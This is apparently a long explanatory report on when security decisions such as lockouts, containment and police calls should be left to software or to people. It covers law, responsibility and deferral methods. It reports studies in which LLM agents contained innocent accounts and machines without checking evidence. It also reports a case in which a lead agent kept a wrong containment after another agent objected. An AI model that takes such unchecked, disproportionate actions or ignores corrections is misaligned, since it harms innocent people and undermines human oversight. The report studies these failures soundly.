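A fixed rule reduced these losses by sending all high-risk alerts straight to analysts and letting the model close others only when it was very confident. In three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, and false alarms fell from about 18 a day to 6. In three new runs, it lost four attacks. The whole system also detected only 17% of attacks of types its rules had not been tuned for. This is one author's preprint about an imaginary company, but it shows how a high closure rate can hide missed attacks.

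Analysts who review a model's conclusions may not catch the attacks it misses. Antipov (2026), in the Russian trade-press article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, reports that analysts who saw an AI verdict of "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts without AI advice. A trade-press summary is weak evidence, but the airport experiments on automation bias also suggest this.

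### When the model can act

*SIR-Bench* counts misses more heavily than false alarms because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm to security. This weighting is reasonable when a person reads the alarm, but when software responds to it by disabling an account or a server, a false alarm can stop somebody's work.

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four models on 40 simulated attacks each and let them isolate computers, block web domains and reset accounts. The last column is calculated from his figures.

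| Model | Attacks in which it contained anything | Attacks in which it contained something wrongly | Wrong containment, among attacks in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |

When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often also cut off innocent accounts or machines. They checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. Barnes credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint than the others. Judging by the last column, much of this restraint came from acting less often, and the model contained nothing in 15 of the 40 attacks.

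Every simulation included an attack, so the test does not show how often the models would cut somebody off when there is no attack. It is also a small, single-author study, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Still, recognising an attack and choosing a proportionate response were clearly separate skills, as in the doorbell camera study.

A second AI agent may notice a mistake without being able to correct it. In one simulated incident from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the lead agent had two servers to choose between and contained the wrong one. An analyst agent objected and identified the right server, but the lead replied that it could not authorise a change, and the wrong decision stayed in the final records.

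### What carries over to buildings

The case for automatic containment depends on how much harm a mistake does. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the harm that acting at once would prevent, and H the harm of acting wrongly. Acting at once is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

p > H ÷ (H + L).

If a wrongful lockout costs £200 in lost work and an early lockout prevents £20,000 of damage, locking the account is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above about 1%. If the account runs a hospital's prescription system and a wrongful lockout does £20,000 of harm, the chance must be above 50%. Software can act on weaker evidence when a lockout can be undone quickly, because a wrongful one then does less harm.

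Some actions in buildings are nearly as easy to undo as a disabled account, but others are not.

| Action | How staff reverse it | What they cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Disable an account | Enable it again | Lost work or a missed deadline |
| Suspend a badge | Reactivate it | Time that a nurse spent locked out of her ward |
| Lock the doors | Unlock them | Harm to anyone shut out with an attacker |
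| Call the police | Cancel the call, if the message reaches the officers | A stop at gunpoint |
| Evacuate | Call people back | Injuries on the stairs |

Waiting can also do permanent damage. The security company Cyber Insight notes in ITWeb's *Cyber Insight urges businesses to test what happens* that restoring access is a different problem from recovering information that has left the organisation. In cyber security, therefore, staff can usually undo a wrongful lockout but often cannot undo the harm from waiting too long. With a suspected gunman, acting wrongly and waiting too long can both kill people. Speed still matters there, but letting the machine act can no longer be justified on the grounds that its mistakes are easier to undo.

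Control rooms could borrow the practice of starting with the narrowest useful action. Cyber Insight suggests that when an account that approves supplier payments shows suspicious activity, blocking the current session may stop a thief with less disruption than disabling the whole account. In a building, software could refuse a suspicious badge at the server room but still accept it at the main entrance. Control rooms could also log each action so that staff can reverse it.

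The two fields also overlap, because computers run many door locks, cameras and industrial machines. In the simulated port, the AI assistant isolated industrial controllers after it detected abnormal commands to systems that regulated a train's speed and unloading. If isolating the controllers caused a collision, reconnecting them would not undo it. Before a company lets cyber security software isolate such equipment, it should test disconnecting each device to check that doors still open from the inside and machinery stops safely.

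## Who answers for a decision shared by a person and a machine?

Suppose security software cuts off a controller at a port, and a train fails to slow down and injures a worker. The worker will want to know who made that decision. "The software did it" is an unsatisfying answer, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the analysts. This is Matusek's second reason for leaving grave decisions to people.

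A control room can send armed officers to search people, shut them inside a building or keep them out of one, usually without their consent. Anyone who does such things to another person owes them a justification. So there must be somebody who can explain the decision, who can change it when the person objects, and who has something to lose if it was wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and complex systems make it harder to work out who is responsible. Software can print reasons for an alert and reopen a case, but it has no job or money to lose if the decision was wrong.

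This shows that somebody must be answerable, but not that a person must approve every action. If a badge reader wrongly refuses an employee, the receptionist can open the door, and the facilities manager can explain the fault and correct it. That is usually enough, because the remedy arrives in time. But an explanation the following week does little for a student whom officers have handcuffed at gunpoint, so somebody has to question the alert before the officers set off.

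Having a person present does not guarantee any of this. At Sainsbury's, Matt Arnold dealt with people throughout, but nobody in the shop could correct the mistake.

### Answering for the decision and for the system

An operator answers for a single decision, but responsibility for the system's pattern of mistakes lies with whoever bought the system, set its threshold and decided how many staff would watch it.

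If a control room sends 960 alerts to one operator in an eight-hour shift, the operator has 30 seconds for each. Wrongly approving 1% of them would mean about 10 mistakes per shift. A manager who has tested the arrangement knows roughly how many mistakes to expect, though nobody can predict which alerts they will involve, and has chosen to accept them. The operator can fairly answer for a mistake that 30 seconds was long enough to catch. The manager should answer for the other mistakes and for allowing only 30 seconds per alert.

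### Machines that nobody can predict

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. People are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

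A machine that keeps learning after delivery disrupts this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have foreseen it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

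Matthias rejects the obvious solution of having a person check the machine. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, he argues that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machines.

Baltimore County uses software to watch thousands of cameras because no staff could watch them all. People can easily check the dozen or so alerts it raises each day, but not all the hours of video in which it found nothing. The gap in responsibility is therefore widest when the software raises no alert or closes an alarm by itself. A person can still answer for how often it misses a threat, provided that somebody has measured this by staging threats.

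Matthias also gives too little weight to the difference between predicting a particular error and predicting how often errors occur. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn down but can still set a premium. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, which accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. That concession covers most of what a control room needs. The gap is also narrower if a detector stops learning before delivery, because the buyer can test the same version that will run on site. It widens again if the supplier updates the detector and nobody repeats the test.

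Some harm will still occur that no reasonable test would have revealed. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for example through insurance and taxes. An organisation could agree in advance to compensate anyone its system wrongly excludes or detains, even if no employee is shown to be at fault.

### Operators who take the blame

In other cases, the wrong person takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

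Her first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error, although the operators had acted on what the control room showed them and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the pipes.

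A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in safety features whenever the system was driving. The driver may bear some blame, since she had been looking down. But her job was to monitor a system that rarely needed intervention and to react within moments when it did, which people do badly.

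Elish also describes how American regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A supplier could defend a veto window in the same way, by arguing that a lockdown was the operator's fault because the operator had ten seconds to stop it and did nothing. The supplier could argue this even if ten seconds was too short for anyone to judge the alert.

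Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the manufacturer was blamed. In the Kenwood lawsuit, the students are suing the school district and the police, so the complaint reaches well beyond the principal who made the call. Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and does not cover legal liability. Her cases are famous accidents, so they don't show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

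Her argument is a good reason not to make the operator accountable by default, but a much weaker reason not to make someone accountable who has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise.

### Oversight as an excuse

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably, because most evidence shows that reviewers are bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm. His more troubling objection is that promising human review makes a poor system look safe enough to adopt, and then lets its owners blame the reviewers.

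Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a face recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system. That seems right, because even if careful detective work might have prevented this arrest, only the chief could have kept the department from depending on it every time.

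Green goes further than the evidence when he treats people as unable to provide oversight. In the London trial he cites, which Fussey and Murray observed, the officers' review was poor but still better than none.

His advice on overrides also suits security badly. He argues that if officials will trust an algorithm only when people frequently overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it. But guns in schools are so rare that reviewers would have to dismiss nearly all the alerts from even an excellent detector. Judging reviewers by how often they agree with the machine has the same flaw. Green reports that under British and European regulators' guidance, a reviewer who agrees too often is a sign that the decision is really automated. But a reviewer who agrees 99.9% of the time may not be paying attention, or the machine may be right that often. Testing the reviewer with staged errors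 can show which is true.

Green opposes leaving the decisions to machines. He wants agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and to win public approval before using it. A school district or police force could do this, but a supermarket has no voters to ask for approval. It could still publish the evidence.

### What control would require

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for telling real control from the appearance of it. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but intend it to apply more widely. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person may be pushing a button by reflex when a light comes on.

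The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. They illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. It gave good results until somebody showed it a husky in the snow. The fire alarm at Parkland failed in a similar way, because it responded to gunfire as if it were a fire.

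The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and what its effects may be, and that others may justifiably hold them to account for it. A responsibility gap arises when no one person understands both. The programmers may know the system's limits but assume that its users will take responsibility, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the system. This could easily happen between a gun detection company and a school.

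On this account, control does not require a person to approve each action. A sprinkler or an automatic earthquake warning can be under meaningful human control if whoever chose its rule properly understood the consequences. An operator who approves 960 alerts in a shift may not control any of them. The account answers much of Elish's and Green's objections because it places the duty on designers and managers as well as the operator.

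However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, and that person may be an engineer in another country whom a wrongly excluded customer will never meet. They also leave open how reliably a system must track the relevant facts. Their two conditions would help an organisation design a system it can answer for, but the customer still needs someone to complain to.

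### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act now sets out duties that describe the human reviewer in some detail for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Two of its articles matter most.

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, as amended up to July 2026, mainly concerns how the provider, the company that supplies the system, designs it. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. For software that controls doors, a safe state should presumably let people get out.

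The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. If a system of a type listed in the Act's Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that they are subject to the system.

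Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for human review. One careless click on "approve" probably would not breach Article 14, because a well-designed system can have a careless user. But an employer that gives an untrained guard 30 seconds per alert would struggle to show that it had provided the competence and support that Article 26 requires. Many firms may not have thought this through. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves oversight.

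The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, usually at a distance, without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is the serious consequences of a wrong match. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Even then, under Article 26, police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based only on a match from recorded footage.

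A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the London trial, officers acted on 14 of about 30 false matches, or 47%. If two officers erred independently at that rate, both would accept a false match in

0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.22,

or 22% of cases. If they looked at the same blurred picture and one had already announced a match, the figure could stay close to 47%. Two hurried clicks would not count as separate verification, but it would be hard to prove that a click was hurried unless the logs recorded how long each person looked.

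The rule also has a narrower reach than a buyer might expect. The table applies it to examples published by the European Commission.

| System | How the Commission treats it | Must two people confirm? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing stadium CCTV with a database after an incident | Remote identification, high-risk | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Identifying a suspected burglar from a camera on private property | Remote identification, high-risk | Yes, unless an exception applies |
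| Checking faces against a list of banned fans at a stadium gate | Not remote, because people step up to the system | No |
| Checking employees' faces at the door to a secure office | Not remote identification | No |
| Reading a concert crowd's mood to decide where to send guards | Emotion recognition | No |
| Detecting trespassers on a railway with thermal cameras | Not biometric identification | No |

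The exclusion for office doors is sensible and follows the wording of the Act. Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) reproduces the list of high-risk uses, which leaves out software whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

The stadium gate is harder to justify, because a fan wrongly turned away suffers the same harm whether he walked up to the camera or it picked him out of a crowd. A shop that scans customers as they walk in would probably need two people to confirm a match, since customers do nothing to take part in the scan.

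Most gun detectors look for objects and do not identify people, so the two-person rule does not apply to them. Another heading in Annex III covers software that dispatches the emergency services or sets their priorities. It might apply to a detector that dispatches the police by itself, but probably not to one that only alerts a control room. A supplier may also argue that its software is exempt because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) require such exemptions to be read narrowly.

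None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as Green quotes it, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

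If the word "solely" is read literally, any human involvement, even a hurried click, would take a decision outside the article. Regulators have tried to close that loophole. The EU's data protection authorities said in their guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the British regulator said that a decision is still automated if a person has merely "rubberstamped" it.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency scored a woman's creditworthiness, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part.

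The same reasoning could apply to a company that supplies a threat score to a control room whose guards nearly always follow it. A guard's click to confirm the score would then not protect the supplier. But the ruling concerned credit, and it is unclear which security decisions affect people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Losing a job because software flagged an employee's movements almost certainly qualifies, while a two-minute wait at a door does not. Removal from a shop is somewhere in between. Article 22 also fits evacuation poorly, because an order to leave a building is not a decision about a particular person.

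Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This writes the regulator's earlier interpretation into law, so a hurried click of approval should not count as meaningful involvement. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and it lets ministers specify cases that do or do not qualify.

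Failing the test now has milder consequences in most cases. An organisation may let software make significant decisions alone if it tells people about them and lets them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, including face data used to identify someone. A British employer could therefore automate badge suspensions more freely than a shop could automate the use of face recognition to exclude customers.

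### US federal agencies

The main American federal rules bind only government agencies. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision must be able to appeal it and have a human review it. Agencies can waive some of these requirements.

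The memorandum's 2024 predecessor listed detecting weapons, choosing to summon first responders, and controlling access to government facilities among the uses presumed to affect safety. Under the broader 2025 definition, software that decides who may enter a federal building is probably covered if a refusal has serious consequences, such as keeping someone from a benefits hearing.

Such a system would still be covered by the rules if a person approved its output with a hurried click, because an output can be the principal basis for a decision that a person formally makes. That click would also be poor oversight, although the memorandum leaves agencies to work out how much time and information a reviewer needs. Companies that run private control rooms have no duties under the memorandum and must look instead to state law, their contracts, and enforcement cases such as the FTC's settlement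 with Rite Aid.

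## How can an organisation decide which decisions to hand over?

The law rules out some arrangements but leaves most of the choice to the organisation. The choice is easier to make one action at a time. "Respond to an intruder" is too broad for a single decision, because the response might be to play a loudspeaker warning, send a guard or call the police, and a mistake does different harm in each case. For each action, the organisation can ask whether software should act as soon as it raises an alert or wait until a person has reviewed the alert.

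### Comparing the costs

The comparison needs six numbers:

- p is the chance that an alert is real.
- F is the cost of acting on a false alarm.
- L is the cost of a miss.
- D is the cost of the delay that review causes when the threat is real.
- h is the share of real threats that reviewers dismiss.
- g is the share of false alarms that reviewers let through.

Acting at once costs F whenever the alert is false, which averages (1 − p)F per alert. With review, every real threat incurs the delay, reviewers dismiss some real threats, and some false alarms still lead to action. The average cost is then p(D + hL) + (1 − p)gF. Ignoring reviewers' pay, review is better when

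(1 − p)(1 − g)F > p(D + hL).

The left side is the cost of the needless actions that reviewers prevent, and the right side is the harm that they add.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a test of this kind in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares their misses and false alarms, weighted by the consequences of each error and the likelihood of a failure. The version here assumes the machine stays and is used to decide whether to add a person.

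Suppose that 5% of alerts are real, a needless action causes a loss of 1 and a missed threat causes a loss of 100. Reviewers dismiss 5% of real threats and approve action on 10% of false alarms. Review then avoids an average loss of 0.95 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.855 per alert by preventing needless actions. If delaying the response to a real threat causes a loss of 5, review adds an average loss of 0.05 × (0.05 × 100 + 5) = 0.5 per alert, so review is better than immediate action. If the delay causes a loss of 50, the added loss rises to 2.75 and immediate action is better.

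Reviewer quality matters as much as the delay. With a delay cost of 5, review is not worthwhile if reviewers dismiss more than about 12% of real threats. The airport screeners who looked for bombs in electrical goods dismissed far more, which supports the case for automatic search.

The organisation can also ignore an alert, at an average cost of pL. With the other numbers unchanged, the cheapest option depends on p as follows.

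| Cost of delay | Ignore the alert | Review it first | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | p below 0.1% | p from 0.1% to 8% | p above 8% |
| 50 | p below 0.2% | p from 0.2% to 1.6% | p above 1.6% |

L is easy to overstate because it should include only the harm that acting on this alert would prevent. If a school counts every death in a shooting, the formula will favour calling the police at once on almost any alert. But people in the building will also call the police when they see a gunman or hear shots, so dismissing a real alert may delay the call by only minutes. People can still disagree about how many stops at gunpoint are justified to avoid that delay, and the formula cannot settle that disagreement.

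### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. If stopping some innocent teenagers prevented a slightly greater harm to other people, stopping them would result in less total harm, but the organisation would still owe the teenagers a justification. It should therefore rule out any option that breaks the law or violates people's rights before it compares harms.

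Attackers can also change p. If a side door unlocks from the outside whenever a smoke detector trips, a burglar can open it with a smoke canister. Staff would not find this risk even in years of records if nobody had exploited the rule before. For each automatic action, they should ask what a hostile person would gain by triggering it.

The reviewers' error rates are averages, and people and machines often misjudge the same pictures. Reviewers may reject 95% of false gun alerts when most show umbrellas and phones, yet approve nearly every alert showing a clarinet held like a rifle. The formula also applies only after an alert, so it doesn't cover threats the software never flags.

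Estimates of p will often be poor. If a district has had 1,000 alerts and no real threat, the true share of real threats could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. In the table, values between 0 and 0.3% support either ignoring alerts or reviewing them, but not acting at once. A rough estimate can therefore be good enough. The organisation should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values, and keep a person in charge if the answer changes.

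### Training a model to choose the cases it passes on

The formula gives one rule for a whole class of alerts. A technique called learning to defer trains software to choose case by case. In the version by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, a classifier proposes an answer and a second component, the rejector, decides whether to use that answer or pass the case to a person. When all mistakes cost the same, the ideal rule is to pass a case on if

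chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the classifier is right.

Suppose a classifier reports 70% confidence that a figure in a loading bay is an intruder, and operators judge such pictures correctly 85% of the time. The case should go to an operator. If the classifier's confidence is 98%, the case should be decided automatically.

The software cannot observe these chances directly, so it learns from past cases that record both the right answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass it on" as one more possible answer. The model gives every answer a score, and the scores add up to 1. Training then tries to reduce this penalty:

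−log(score of the right answer) − m × log(score of "pass it on"),

where m is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The second term rewards the model for passing on the kinds of case that people get right.

In one test, a classifier and a simulated person shared the task of naming the object in small photographs. The simulated person was right 95.2% of the time, and the two together were right 96.3%. The classifier kept about half of the pictures and got 99.2% of those right.

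An organisation that uses such a system for access decisions can miss a serious bias if it tests its software and its staff separately, because combining them can make the bias worse. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a classifier for offensive tweets had a false positive rate 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. The simulated expert's gap was 3 points. A simpler deferral method that combined the two had a gap of 45 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better.

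Emergencies provide very little training data. Mozannar and Sontag prove a limit on how far the trained system can fall short of the best available one, and the limit is tighter when the data contain more of the expert's mistakes. A school district with 12 gun alerts a day, 1% of which need the police, would have about 44 such alerts a year. If reviewers dismissed 5% of them, the model would get about two examples a year of the most serious mistake. The data would also include hundreds of harmless objects that reviewers had wrongly passed on as threats, so the model might learn mainly to avoid that error.

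Fraud detection has more data. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, used a million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. Their method gives costly mistakes more weight and limits how many cases each analyst receives. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, although the analysts were simulated. They also warn against training the classifier together with the rejector, which decides which cases to pass to people, because the classifier then performs badly on those cases if nobody is available to take them. In a control room, that could happen whenever the only night-shift operator is on the telephone.

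Choosing which cases people review can also change how well they judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods passed 10% of all cases to people, they included between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. That is far more than a random selection would include, but the software still decided more than half of these serious cases alone.

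In the same paper, 226 people sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. When half the pictures were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they classified 62% of them correctly. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers. Studies of visual search usually find the opposite, that people miss whatever is rare. Trained operators who know that most alerts are false may not behave like these volunteers, but an organisation should measure h and g on the mix of alerts that its reviewers will see.

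Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's method tracks a person's recent accuracy and passes them fewer cases when it drops. In tests with simulated people sorting photographs, accuracy was about 1 to 3 percentage points higher than with a method that ignored time.

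When a control room operator is tired at four in the morning, bringing in a relief operator is safer than letting the software take over more decisions. The software may judge those cases poorly, and it learns whether the operator was right only from the cases it passes on, so it may not detect when the operator recovers.

A similar difficulty is that deferral systems tend to favour whichever expert is usually best and overlook rarely needed specialists, as Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*. Their experts were other models, but a system that always sends alerts to the duty operator might likewise never learn when to call in a specialist such as a chemist.

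A language model could instead decide when to ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests this with 156 invented scenarios, some of which vary the stakes or whether anyone can undo the action. The three students who supplied the reference answers agreed only moderately about when a model should ask. How models judged an action also differed from what they did when they had tools, and the study could not explain why.

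Learning to defer is therefore best suited to frequent alarms whose outcomes staff can check, such as propped-open doors. For rare and serious actions, a fixed rule outside the model should require human approval, so that high model confidence cannot bypass it.

### What happens if nobody answers

The same numbers can help set the default action for when nobody answers an alert. In the first example, where delay causes harm worth 5, acting late would prevent harm worth 0.05 × (100 − 5) = 4.75 per alert and cause needless actions worth 0.95, so the software should act. If only 0.5% of alerts were real, acting late would prevent harm worth 0.475 and cause needless actions worth 0.995, so the software should do nothing. Review has the lowest expected loss in both cases, but the first case suits a veto window and the second suits approval before action.

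A veto window must be long enough for an operator to judge the alert and short enough that waiting does little harm. Drills can measure how long operators need. If 95% of them can find the right camera and decide within 40 seconds, a 45-second window is reasonable for a spreading leak. No veto window will work for a door that an attacker will reach in 10 seconds, so the organisation has to decide whether the system should lock it at once or wait for approval.

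It helps to use two timers, as the positive alarm sequence does for fires. The short one checks whether anyone is at the desk, and the longer one allows time for the review.

Even a reviewer who has time may hesitate. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, asked controllers, pilots and dispatchers to work through incidents in a planned air traffic system where controllers would step in only for exceptions. Stepping in early was hard to justify, and stepping in late was just as difficult. A control room should therefore state in advance what justifies a veto and not punish an operator who follows the rule and turns out to be wrong.

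The number of staff matters as much as the length of the veto window. Suppose each review takes 2 minutes. One operator can keep up with 20 alerts an hour, but if a storm brings 60, the operator can review only 30. After an hour, the other 30 are still waiting, and a new alert has to wait another hour for review. With a 2-minute veto window, most actions would go ahead before anyone had reviewed them. If the system needed approval before acting, few actions would happen in time.

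*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) shows that fixed thresholds for sending posts to moderators work badly when the number of posts or moderators varies. It proposes sending a post for review only if the benefit outweighs the delay to other posts. This suits a social network, but in a control room it would leave more alerts to the default action during a storm or an attack. A control room should instead have enough staff for its busiest periods, or an agreement with a second centre that can take the overflow. A simulation like the one Facebook built for its content reviewers (*QUEST*, 2021) can estimate how many people this needs.

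### Who decides, and who hears about a cancellation

Each type of alert needs one decision-maker on each shift, with a named deputy. Everyone else can supply information, but two people should not be able to give the police opposite answers about the same picture. Staff who see a gun should still call for help at once.

A cancellation should bind everyone who received the alert. At Kenwood, the reviewers' correct decision did not stop the principal's call. The following rules would make a repeat less likely:

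1. Each alert has a number and a single page showing its current status, so that nobody can open the picture without seeing that a reviewer has cancelled it.
2. The software sends the cancellation to every recipient by the same route as the alert, and each of them must acknowledge it.
3. If anyone has called the police, the decision-maker telephones the dispatcher and asks for confirmation that the officers on their way have heard.
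4. Nobody may act on the cancelled alert, but a new sighting starts a new one.

The third rule is the most important, because the school's software can't reach a patrol car.

### Drills and logs

Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation may increase operators' problems when it leaves them responsible for abnormal conditions. In a control room, software that handles every ordinary alarm removes the operator's daily practice. Drills need to replace that practice and should include an unanswered alert, a convincing but wrong alert, and a cancellation after the police have set off.

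Drills also measure h, which can't be estimated from real threats because they are too rare. A reliable estimate requires a fairly large number of staged threats. If reviewers dismiss 3 of 60, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 14%, which is above the 12% at which review stopped being worthwhile in the first example. If they dismiss 10 of 200, the observed rate is again 5%, but the true rate is unlikely to be above 9%.

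For each alert, the log should record what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, what the reviewer decided and what turned out to be true. The organisation can then replace its guesses for p and g with measurements. It should repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes the software.

### Six decisions

The table applies the method to six decisions. Where no reliable numbers exist, it uses evidence from earlier sections. It assumes the law allows each arrangement.

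| Decision | Who decides | If nobody responds | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a fire exit when the fire alarm sounds | The machine, at once | The exit is already unlocked | A locked exit can kill people, and an unlocked one usually does little harm |
| Evacuate after a smoke alarm | The machine, after a veto window if trained staff are on site and otherwise at once | Everyone leaves | Fire grows quickly, and a needless evacuation is rarely serious |
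| Lock the outer doors against entry after a gun alert | The machine, at once; a person decides whether to tell everyone to hide | The doors stay locked from the outside | An attacker may reach the door before a reviewer can judge the picture, and staff can reopen it in seconds |
| Admit a paramedic who has no badge | The operator | The door stays shut and the intercom rings at a second control room | The best evidence comes from telephone calls, and a door that opened by default would admit any burglar who waited |
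| Remove a shopper after a watchlist match | The employee who speaks to the shopper | The shopper carries on | A mistake humiliates an innocent person, and waiting usually costs the shop little |
| Request armed police after a camera alert | A trained reviewer | A second reviewer receives the alert, and the software makes no call | Most such alerts are false, and nobody can undo a stop at gunpoint |

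Automating the locks on the outer doors is the least certain of these choices. If students are outside when a gunman arrives, the lock may keep them outside with him. A school with a busy playground should have someone at the door who can let students in, or leave this decision to a person as well.

The placement of the police call could change if better evidence became available. Suppose that 0.5% of camera alerts show a real shooting. The school adds microphones that detect 80% of shootings and sound falsely during 1 in 1,000 of the camera's false alarms. When both raise an alert, the chance of a real shooting is

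(0.005 × 0.8) ÷ (0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.001) ≈ 0.80,

or 80%. At that level, calling the police at once would be reasonable, with a person checking the picture while officers are on their way. The school would first have to establish that the camera and the microphones rarely make the same mistake. A starting pistol at a school sports day would set off both.
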